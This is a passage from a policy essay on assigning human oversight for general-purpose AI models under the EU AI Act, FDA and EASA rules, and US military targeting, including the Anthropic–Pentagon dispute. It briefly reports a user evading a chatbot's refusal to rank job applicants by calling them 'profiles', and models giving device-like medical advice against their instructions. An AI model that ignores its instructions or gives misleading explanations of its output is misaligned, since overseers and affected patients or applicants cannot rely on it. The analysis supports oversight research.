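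Who is responsible for what depends on how the maker describes the chatbot. In the first scenario, the maker sells it as "one assistant for everything you do at work", gives hiring as an example use, and prohibits hiring decisions only in its terms of service. In the second, the maker sells it as a tool for drafting and summarising documents. All the maker's materials exclude evaluating people, and the chatbot refuses obvious requests to rank applicants. The manager gets around the refusal by asking it to sort "profiles" by how well they match a description.

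| | Broad description | Narrow description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot high-risk as sold? | Yes, under paragraph 12 | No |
| Who is the provider of the high-risk system? | The chatbot's maker | Probably the employer, under Article 25 |
| Who designs the oversight? | The chatbot's maker | The employer |
| Who assigns a person to oversee the ranking? | The employer | The employer |
| Who must supply information about the system's limits? | The chatbot's maker, in its instructions and documentation | The employer, perhaps without help from the maker |

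Under the broad description, the employer is a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using the system, and inform workers' representatives and any affected staff beforehand. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious risk, it must stop using it and alert the provider or distributor and the authorities.

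The chatbot's maker would have to supply instructions that make this supervision possible. Useful information would include how often the ranking changes when the recruiter uploads the same applications in a different order, how accurately the chatbot reads foreign qualifications, and whether it ranks otherwise identical applicants differently if their names suggest another sex or ethnicity. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not help the recruiter much.

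The recruiter also needs a way to find good applicants whom the chatbot rejected. If 28 of the 280 rejected applicants deserved an interview, a recruiter who read 30 of the 280 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. At ten minutes each, this would take five hours, compared with nearly 47 hours for all 280. But the sample would include only three of the 28 on average, so if it reveals a bad ranking, the employer should discard the ranking and read the rest.

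Under the narrow description, the employer needs the same information but would have to produce it itself. It can test the chatbot by changing names or the order of applications, but it can't easily find out what the maker learned in its own tests or whether a recent update changed the results. Because the maker clearly excluded high-risk uses, the main duty to cooperate doesn't require it to hand over its documentation. The employer can therefore expect less help from a maker that states its restriction more clearly, although the applicants face the same risk.

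It isn't entirely certain that the employer becomes a provider in the second version. An intended purpose comes from the provider's own materials, and a manager's unusual request does not change them. In DLA Piper's view, whoever determines the use sets the purpose in the regulatory sense and may take on the provider's duties. This is more convincing if the company makes the chatbot a regular part of hiring than if one manager tries it once, which may be only a foreseeable misuse.

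The answer would be clearer if the employer's programmers bought access to the underlying model and built their own ranking tool, because they would have developed a new system with a recruitment purpose. The definition of "putting into service" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* includes supplying a system for one's own use, so the employer could be a provider even if it never sold the tool.

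### Whether the rule covers too many assistants

Companies have good reason to object to paragraph 12. People buy general assistants because they are useful for many things, and any capable one can rank applicants, mark essays or judge whether a customer should get a loan. If a broad description is enough to make an assistant high-risk, a rule meant for a limited set of dangerous uses would cover almost every general assistant on the market, including those that people use mainly for recipes and emails.

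Classifying the assistant as high-risk also doesn't give anyone a specific task to oversee. Its maker would have to design oversight for recruiters, teachers and loan officers, who each need to recognise different errors. The maker could write separate instructions for each use, but that would be a lot of work, and many makers would probably exclude high-risk uses instead. Employers that ignored the exclusion would then be in the same position as the employer with the narrow description.

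The main reply is that, without such a rule, responsibility for foreseeable uses might fall only on people who can't fix the system. A company could profit from selling its chatbot to recruiters while its terms of service left them with all the responsibility. Teichmann's criteria for assigning duties include foreseeability, benefit and control. All three give the chatbot's maker some responsibility, because it can foresee that customers will use the chatbot to rank applicants, earns money when they do, and can change how the chatbot responds.

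"Nobody" is an overstatement, because the employer would often become the provider under Article 25. But a small employer may not know this, and it can do little to test or alter the chatbot. The reply is therefore strongest when the maker advertises the use or knows that many customers rely on it, and weaker when the maker has only built something capable and described it in general terms.

The draft guidelines treat an AI system intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. EPD reports that they exclude general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against this use, such as a chatbot that tells users it can't give voting advice or one that provides only neutral facts about parties and voting procedures. EPD wants the Commission to state more clearly which safeguards are sufficient, since the draft also suggests that a chatbot without them could count as a voting-advice tool.

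The European Parliament and Council wrote a more explicit test of this kind into the 2026 amendment, for systems that can create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has prohibited providers from marketing a system if producing such material is its intended purpose, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider whose system has a harmless purpose can therefore still breach the ban if it doesn't take adequate precautions.

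The same test would make paragraph 12 fairer, because it would consider what a provider did to prevent a use as well as how it described the product. But it would be harder to apply to recruitment. A filter can often recognise a prohibited image whatever the user's purpose, but it would need to know the purpose to judge a request to sort a list of people, which is harmless when a coach is choosing a football team. Users can also easily hide their purpose, as the disguised requests in Lei and colleagues' experiment show. Regulators would have to decide how many such requests a reasonable safeguard may miss.

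### When the duties begin

Article 14 does not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Already apply |
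| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. For products made in batches, only the first unit has to be on the market by then, so a company can keep selling an unchanged design without complying. This rule is hard to apply to chatbots because their makers update them often. Replacing the underlying model would probably be a significant change, but a small adjustment to the chatbot's instructions might not be.

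If the employer's chatbot is on the market by November 2027 and its design stays the same, the employer might therefore use it to rank applicants for years without the Act's oversight duties applying. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.

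## Medical and aviation rules applied to language models

The EU has postponed its oversight duties for high-risk AI, but medical and aviation regulators have long required companies to state what a product is for before they assess it. Companies now want to build language models into medical devices and aircraft, so these regulators have to work out how that requirement applies to the models.

### Intended use in US device law

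In US law, a product's purpose largely determines whether it is a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically focuses on that purpose (DiAngelo, *What does the advent of generative AI mean*, 2024). An app that turns a doctor's speech into text generally isn't a medical device, but the same app probably would be if its maker sold it to detect Parkinson's disease from changes in a patient's voice.

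A device's "intended use" is its general purpose. The FDA infers it from labels, advertising and other evidence, so a company can't escape regulation merely by denying a purpose that its marketing promotes. The "indications for use" are more specific and name the condition and patients the device is for. For example, the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, a diabetes app, limits the app to medication management for adults diagnosed with type 2 diabetes.

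These statements also affect the evidence a company needs. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A new kind of device usually needs a more demanding review, called De Novo. An assistant that answers questions about any illness would have no obvious equivalent on the market and no particular group of patients to test it on.

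### The FDA's approach to generative AI since 2024

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) lists evaluation before sale, risk management and monitoring after sale as the main topics. According to DiAngelo, the agency raised the concern in its documents for the meeting that its existing legal framework might not accommodate such technology. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, and experts warned that people were turning to unregulated chatbots for support.

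In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper which states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and that it does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Formal policy may take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

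The paper rates risk on two scales, one for what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and one for how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that explains what cholesterol is would score low on both, and software that changes a patient's insulin dose by itself would score high on both. Covington points out that the paper does not match these ratings to the three existing device classes or specify how much evidence each rating requires. The paper also leaves open which software counts as a device.

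The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment for generative devices because they may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. Under this approach, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, a device would first have to meet benchmarks, and the company would then confirm its performance in clinical settings. This rule would differ from testing a device across its stated conditions but serve the same purpose. It may work less well for models than for doctors, because an examiner can assume that a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia correctly will do so again if the patient phrases the complaint differently, whereas language models have sometimes failed when researchers only reworded a request.

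Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. If a device makes no dangerous error in 1,000 representative test conversations, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit of its error rate at about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That would still allow up to about 3,000 dangerous errors in a million conversations a year. Monitoring could reveal these errors only after patients had encountered them, and only if someone recognised them.

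A general-purpose model used in a medical device gets no approval of its own. The company that makes the finished device must evaluate it, even if another company developed the model. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information for device makers to refer to in their submissions. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing this information would not authorise the model for any device use. The EU's AI Act divides duties in much the same way.

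A developer can also update a model after a device maker has evaluated it, so the device maker may lose control over which version its device uses. The FDA therefore asked for comments on contracts and technical controls that would help device makers detect and respond to updates. For example, the maker of a hospital's triage software could keep using a fixed version of a model until it had repeated its safety tests on the new one.

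The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors argue technology companies should be responsible for these devices because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is reasonable for testing, since a doctor sees too few cases to measure a model's error rate. But a developer does not see the patient, so it can't replace the doctor's judgment in a particular case.

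### A language model connected to a dose calculator

UpDoc comes closest to being an authorised medical product based on a general language model. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025 (FDA, 2025). In June 2026, its maker announced it as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*.

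The consultancy Innolitics pieced together how the app probably works from FDA documents and patents in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026):

1. A clinician sets the patient's dosing instructions, blood sugar targets and safety limits.
2. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text.
3. The conversational software turns these reports into structured data.
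4. A fixed algorithm calculates the next insulin dose from the data and the clinician's settings.
5. The app tells the patient the result, or refers the case to a person if it falls outside the plan.

The language model therefore handles the conversation but does not choose the dose. The FDA could compare UpDoc with d-Nav, an earlier product that calculates insulin doses for the same kind of patient, and it classified both as drug dose calculators. The submission included no clinical testing of UpDoc itself, although Stanford researchers had earlier run a randomised trial of voice-based AI for managing insulin prescriptions.

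With this design, the model can't invent a dose, but it can pass the wrong information to the algorithm. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the software records 150, the algorithm will work correctly but calculate a dose for the wrong reading. The app can reduce this risk by repeating the number and asking the patient, who is looking at the meter, to confirm it.

The FDA also approved a plan that lets the company make certain changes without a new submission. According to Innolitics, these changes must preserve the fixed dosing logic. The company might, for example, use the plan to improve how the app understands accents, but it couldn't use it to let a language model calculate the dose.

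It is unclear whether UpDoc counts as an authorised generative AI device. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. Perhaps the agency considers UpDoc a dose calculator because the generative part makes no clinical decision. UpDoc's public record mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and Innolitics could not tell whether the company's June announcement meant the December clearance or a newer one. Whether or not UpDoc counts as a generative AI device, the FDA has not authorised a general model to decide on treatment.

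UpDoc is a clear case of the same rule transferring. The FDA asked for a stated use, a defined group of patients and an equivalent product, as it would for a calculator with buttons. It could ask for the same things because the language model changed how patients enter their information but not what the product does.

### Products short of authorisation

The therapy company Limbic has joined an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. Limbic's AI voice agent delivers 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone "with clinician oversight", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. That phrase could mean that a clinician listens live or only reads the transcript the next day.

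Harrison.ai, a radiology company, announced in November 2026 that the FDA had given its report-drafting software "breakthrough" status. This status does not allow the company to sell the software. Only 16% of breakthrough devices have received permission to be sold, according to the company's statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

| Product | What the AI does | Position with the FDA |
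|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Discusses insulin doses that a fixed algorithm calculates | Cleared in December 2025 |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Drafts a report for a radiologist to edit and approve | Breakthrough status, but not cleared |
| Limbic's phone therapy | Conducts therapy sessions | In the TEMPO pilot, without authorisation |
| Dexcom's glucose feature | Gives wellness tips based on a user's readings | No submission needed, according to Dexcom |
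| General chatbots | Answer health questions among many others | Outside the FDA's purview at present |

The table is not ordered from safest to most dangerous. A general chatbot may answer the same insulin question as UpDoc, but without a clinician's settings or a fixed algorithm.

### Medical advice from general chatbots

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether general models give answers that resemble the output of a regulated device for supporting clinical decisions. The researchers presented two popular language models with simulated clinical scenarios. Both readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios, although the FDA had authorised neither for that purpose.

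*How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, from Penn LDI, where Weissman is a fellow, reports that the models did so even when the researchers had instructed them not to, and most often in simulated emergencies. This suggests that instructions alone may not keep a model within its intended use. But refusing to advise someone in an emergency may not be safer, as with the crisis helpline.

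Weissman and colleagues conclude that formal clinical use of language models would need regulation. Their experiment tested what two models could produce in early 2025. It did not measure how often clinicians asked for device-like advice, whether they followed it or how patients fared. Newer models may follow instructions better, but even one that followed them perfectly would still give device-like advice to any user who wasn't subject to the instruction, so the regulatory problem would remain.

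Intended use depends on a company's claims and conduct, which don't determine what a general model can do. A patient can ask a chatbot about chest pain even if the company sells it for general questions. In *AI in Medicine* (Martin and Peile, 2026), two Harvard student researchers argue that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, already has an intended use that includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should treat it as an unregulated device. Their case is stronger for a service with "health" in its name than for a general chatbot that someone asks about a rash.

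The patient-safety nonprofit ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. The list reflects expert judgment and includes no estimate of how many people chatbots have harmed.

When a doctor consults a general chatbot, the hospital's rules and the doctor's professional duties still apply, but a patient using one at home has no such protection. The FDA's system therefore leaves out the people least able to check the chatbot's answers.

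### Whether professional review catches the errors

American law also relies on professional review when it exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from device regulation. Among other conditions, a health professional must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports that the FDA interpreted these conditions more generously in guidance it updated in 2026, so some software that predicts a patient's risk, which the FDA would previously have regulated, may now be exempt. The article also acknowledges that a professional may fail to catch a language model's wrong recommendation.

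The exemption makes sense only if professionals usually catch wrong recommendations. One reason to think they do is that doctors have the training and patient records to judge them, unlike most of the supervisors who watched cars or missile batteries. But doctors are busy, fluent text is easy to accept, and automation bias affects experts too.

Harrison.ai reports that showing radiologists a draft reduced their reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In the company's separate internal tests, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. Neither result measures how often radiologists notice when the draft itself is wrong. To measure that, a trial has to give some clinicians deliberately flawed advice and compare their decisions with those of clinicians given correct advice.

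A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the missing number. Suppose radiologists working alone would miss 100 abnormalities a year. If drafts contain 63 of these and the radiologists accept them all, only 37 remain. But suppose the drafts also omit 200 abnormalities that the radiologists would have found alone. If they fail to notice 40% of these omissions, they miss another 80, for a total of 117, which is more than they would have missed without the drafts. They would have to catch about 69% of the omissions to do as well as they would alone.

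There is some reason to doubt that they would. People overseeing a coding agent in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed well under half of its hidden defects. Programming differs from radiology, and experienced radiologists may do much better, but that experiment at least planted errors for people to find. As a simple precaution, radiologists could look at the scan and note any findings before seeing the draft. This would give up some of the 49% time saving, which is perhaps why companies prefer to show the draft first.

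### Operational domains in aviation

Aviation regulators also start from a system's intended function. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, wants evidence that an AI system performs that function safely within its "declared operational domain". This evidence includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and control over changes. The agency also insists that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

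EASA's guidance uses three related descriptions, which Werner and Christensen set out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Suppose a company wants to use a camera and an AI model to help pilots find the runway:

- The concept of operations explains how the crew will use the system, for instance as a cross-check during the final approach.
- The operational domain covers the whole system, and might include paved runways, daylight and a minimum visibility.
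- The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the AI component, and might limit the camera's angle, the brightness of the image and the apparent width of the runway.

This usage is narrower than in driving, where an ODD applies to a complete feature. The distinction is useful because an aircraft can be inside its operational domain while the AI component is outside its own. On a clear day, for example, low sun may dazzle the camera, and the system then needs to detect that the image is unusable.

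The domain also determines which data developers need. If the system must recognise runways from five kilometres away, the training and test data must include images taken from that distance. EASA calls the evidence for this process "learning assurance". The concept of a domain is still partly undeveloped even in aviation, because EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define one. Werner and Christensen therefore propose tables and procedures for doing so.

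EASA grades AI systems by the human's role. Level 1 systems assist a person, as an AI would by highlighting a runway on a display. Level 2 systems work with people as a team, through either "cooperation" or "collaboration". In cooperation, the AI carries out its assigned part of a task to help the user reach a goal. In collaboration, the two pursue a shared goal and can adjust who does what. For example, an AI could discuss with the crew which airport to divert to and revise the plan as the weather changes. Collaboration comes close to the teaming that Tsamados and colleagues recommend, except that EASA also requires a declared domain.

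In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, which covers levels 1 and 2. It planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes a later stage of the agency's work, which covers more advanced automation.

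### Language models in aircraft and workshops

It is less clear whether this framework covers language models. The first proposal covers "data-driven" AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning, and this wording does not exclude language models, which also learn from data. An independent essay, mefby's *EASA AI Concept Paper*, reads the agency's guidance as explicitly including them. But inclusion would not amount to approval. A developer would still have to meet the guidance's requirements, some of which would be hard to meet with a language model.

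The developer of an assistant that answers mechanics' questions about one type of aircraft can easily specify the aircraft type, the language and the edition of the maintenance manual, and software can check all three. The range of questions is much harder to specify, because no measurement of a sentence corresponds to the brightness of an image or the distance to a runway. For example, the assistant can reasonably answer "How tight should this be?" if it knows which bolt the mechanic means, but guessing would be dangerous.

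The developer could borrow UpDoc's solution and have the language model identify the part, ask the mechanic to confirm it and retrieve the tightening value verbatim from the manual. The ODD would then only have to cover identifying parts, which the developer could test against a finite list. A model that composed its own repair instructions would need a much broader ODD, probably one that nobody could yet define well enough to certify.

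Pilots' representatives object to opacity as well as to the breadth of the domain. The European Cockpit Association considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Researchers can explain only parts of what happens inside a large language model, so this standard would, for now, rule out using one for any safety-critical task. Using one to retrieve text from a manual might still be allowed, since a mechanic can trace the answer to a page.

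EASA applies the driving rule to runway cameras, where each term in the rule has a measurable meaning. So far, it has applied mainly the rule's vocabulary to language models. The term "operational design domain" will impose a comparable requirement on these models only when developers can state which requests fall inside the domain and show that the system recognises those that fall outside it.

A mechanic can also type the question into a general chatbot on a phone. EASA's AI framework doesn't cover this use because nobody has submitted the chatbot for any aviation function. But EU maintenance rules already require mechanics to work from approved data, and an authorised person must certify the work before the aircraft flies again. These rules give the mechanic a duty to look up the right answer, though they don't stop the mechanic from trusting a wrong one. When a chatbot tells a patient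 something about insulin, nobody has a similar duty to check it.

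## General-purpose models in military targeting

A commander who consults a chatbot must still obey the laws of war, just as a mechanic who consults one must still work from approved data. Armed forces also have rules on autonomous weapons, so a general-purpose model used in targeting enters a field that already regulates oversight. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The U.S. military has confirmed using AI tools in its conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

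### Weapons and decision support

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it normally doesn't cover a model that summarises intelligence, ranks targets or drafts a plan of attack for someone to approve.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), written by a US Army lawyer, describes this as a regulatory gap and gives the example of three systems that the military tested in 2020. TITAN combines data from many sources, Prometheus recognises threats in the data and generates coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches targets with weapons. Together they carry out many of the steps between detecting a target and firing at it. But none of them is a weapon, so the directive doesn't apply unless someone builds them into one, and they would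 probably never get the legal review that new weapons receive.

Other rules still apply, including the laws of war and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Those principles require staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. However, DiNapoli found little public policy on using AI to develop targets. Classified rules may go further.

Whether the directive covers a model can depend on where the model's output goes. A model that gives an officer a ranked list of targets is supporting a decision. If the list instead goes straight to a drone that attacks the first item, the model and the drone together select and engage a target, and the directive would probably cover the combination.

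### One target from data to strike

In one of DiNapoli's hypothetical cases, an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets in an area. Suppose the area is a town, and a general-purpose model searches 40,000 reports, images and intercepted messages, finds 200 possible targets and lists ten. The fourth is a warehouse, which the model describes as an ammunition store confirmed by three sources.

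American doctrine divides planned targeting into six steps. The table shows how they might work for the warehouse.

| Step | What the model might do | What a person decides | What that person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | Draft a summary of the situation | The commander decides to cut the enemy's ammunition supply | The commander's own orders |
| Target development | Find 200 candidates and list ten | An analyst accepts the warehouse as a valid target | The three sources, if there is time to open them |
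| Capabilities analysis | Suggest a weapon and estimate the damage | Planners choose the weapon | The weapon's known effects and a map of nearby buildings |
| Commander's decision | Summarise the case for the strike | The commander approves, refuses or asks for more information | Mostly the summary and the staff's advice |
| Execution | Update the plan | The crew attack or call off the strike | What they can see of the warehouse at the time |
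| Assessment | Draft a damage report | Analysts judge the result | Images taken afterwards |

A person makes a decision at every step, and the strike needs the commander's approval, but by then the model has already shaped what the commander knows. If all three sources repeat a claim by one informant, the summary makes weak evidence look strong. If the model leaves out a clinic at the back of the building, the commander will weigh the expected civilian harm without the most important fact. The commander can reject the warehouse as a target, but never sees the 190 candidates that the model left off the list.

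Speed makes these mistakes harder to catch. If four analysts each work 12 hours a day and need three hours to check a target against the original sources, they can check 16 targets a day. If the model supplies 100 a day and the commander wants all of them reviewed, the analysts have about 29 minutes for each.

Israel's experience suggests that this could happen. Its Gospel system, which may not use a general-purpose model, recommends targets to human analysts. The Israeli military often ran out of good targets in earlier conflicts, but according to press reports cited by DiNapoli, it can now assemble them faster than it can attack them. Some reports also questioned the targets' quality. The military says its goal is for the system's recommendations to fully match the identifications people make. As with radiologists and draft reports, this is a strong check only if the analysts reach their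 own view before seeing the recommendation.

### Whether approval is still control

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using the phrase "human in the loop", partly because it sets no minimum for what the human must do. The phrase also draws attention away from designers. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, but the NTSB found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely.

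DiNapoli would instead require meaningful human control throughout targeting, and considers control generally meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise this control by designing and testing a system, operating it or supervising it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. They don't have to repeat the machine's work. The analyst shapes the list of targets by writing a careful prompt. But if the platform's developers don't understand how it produces the list, DiNapoli considers the analyst's control an illusion.

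This standard is hard for language models to meet because their workings are still only partly understood. DiNapoli accepts that understanding can also come from extensive testing, much as Kepler understood how the planets move before Newton explained why. But testers need to know what to test. They can measure how often software mistakes a bus for a military truck, but not how well a model will handle everything an intelligence officer might ask. The standard would therefore work best if the Pentagon approved models for particular targeting tasks.

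Some people think existing procedures can already provide enough control. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said the key issue was ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, through practical steps from design to deployment. John Tramazzo, whom DiNapoli cites as an opposing voice, argues that letting AI nominate targets is not inherently illegal, unethical or immoral.

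Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* summarises law professor Leah West's argument that military AI can comply with existing law if commanders exercise "appropriate care". In her view, commanders need predictable systems and more than basic training, and must hold back when using a system might break the law, even if this puts their own forces at greater risk. She says commanders who rely on AI carelessly could face criminal liability. Heather Roff, who co-wrote the 2016 briefing paper on meaningful human control, now worries that people may prefer older, more harmful weapons simply because a human fires them.

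The defenders are right that commanders have always relied on summaries. A staff officer's list also leaves things out, and no commander could read 40,000 reports. But a commander can question the officer and learn over months how far to trust their judgment. A model can answer questions too, but its explanation of a ranking may not be the real reason for it, even if it is plausible.

DiNapoli believes that the Pentagon already applies something close to meaningful human control in practice, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to write an explicit standard that includes target development. The warehouse case is a good argument for doing so, because a general duty of care gives an analyst with 29 minutes little guidance on which sources to open. Approval is still control if the commander or staff can examine evidence the model didn't select and have time to use it, but without that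 access and time, the commander can only veto items on the model's list.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current AI is not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might eventually prove critical for national defence. He was also concerned about surveillance, because the government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, which AI could combine into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

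Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he called the request to allow "all lawful purposes" common sense and said it would stop Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations. If the Pentagon intended neither use, the dispute was largely about who should set the limits, though it may also have been about definitions. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's proposed compromise included legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

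On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and on 3 March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk.

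Neither restriction would have prevented the strike on the warehouse. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely, and listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses. Anthropic also could do little to enforce its restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that the restrictions were purely contractual and that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government version of Claude gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

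### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement as Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

The published contract terms may prohibit less than the red line on weapons does. They permit "all lawful purposes" and prohibit the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The terms also prohibit the model from taking over high-stakes decisions that require human approval, but a model that ranks targets for a commander leaves the decision to the commander.

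OpenAI also relies on technical measures. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that the company controls, and staff with security clearance help oversee their use. OpenAI says it can verify that nobody crosses its red lines, which Anthropic could not do from its position. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is convincing for weapons that have to work without a connection, but less so for a drone that stays in contact with a distant server. Software that monitors requests might also detect an order to attack but not whether an analyst had checked a recommended target.

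On 2 March the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially acquired data. The ban addresses part of Amodei's concern. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the contract's restrictions, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. But the published text dates the directive only in a sentence about testing, and the sentence on human control refers to Pentagon policy without a date. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) discussed this problem within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* It has become more pressing since the White House ordered a review of the directive. The full contract, however, may contain clearer wording.

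### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the government had used two different procurement laws. In California, district judge Lin (2026) temporarily blocked the government's measures in March but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. In August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

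The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that, under a 2018 law, a supplier can be a risk if it manipulates how its product works, whatever its motive. Anthropic said it had no "kill switch", but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy.

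The majority thus saw a security risk in the kind of influence that DiNapoli counts as human control. Developers have this influence because they set many of a system's limits before anyone uses it. But DiNapoli has in mind developers and testers who help carry out the military's wishes, whereas Anthropic wanted to prevent some of what the military wished to do. Judge Henderson, in dissent, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a company that openly enforces its restrictions.

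The Pentagon went ahead with its separation from Anthropic during the litigation. Vincent (2026) reported its plans in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

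### Usage policy, contract or directive

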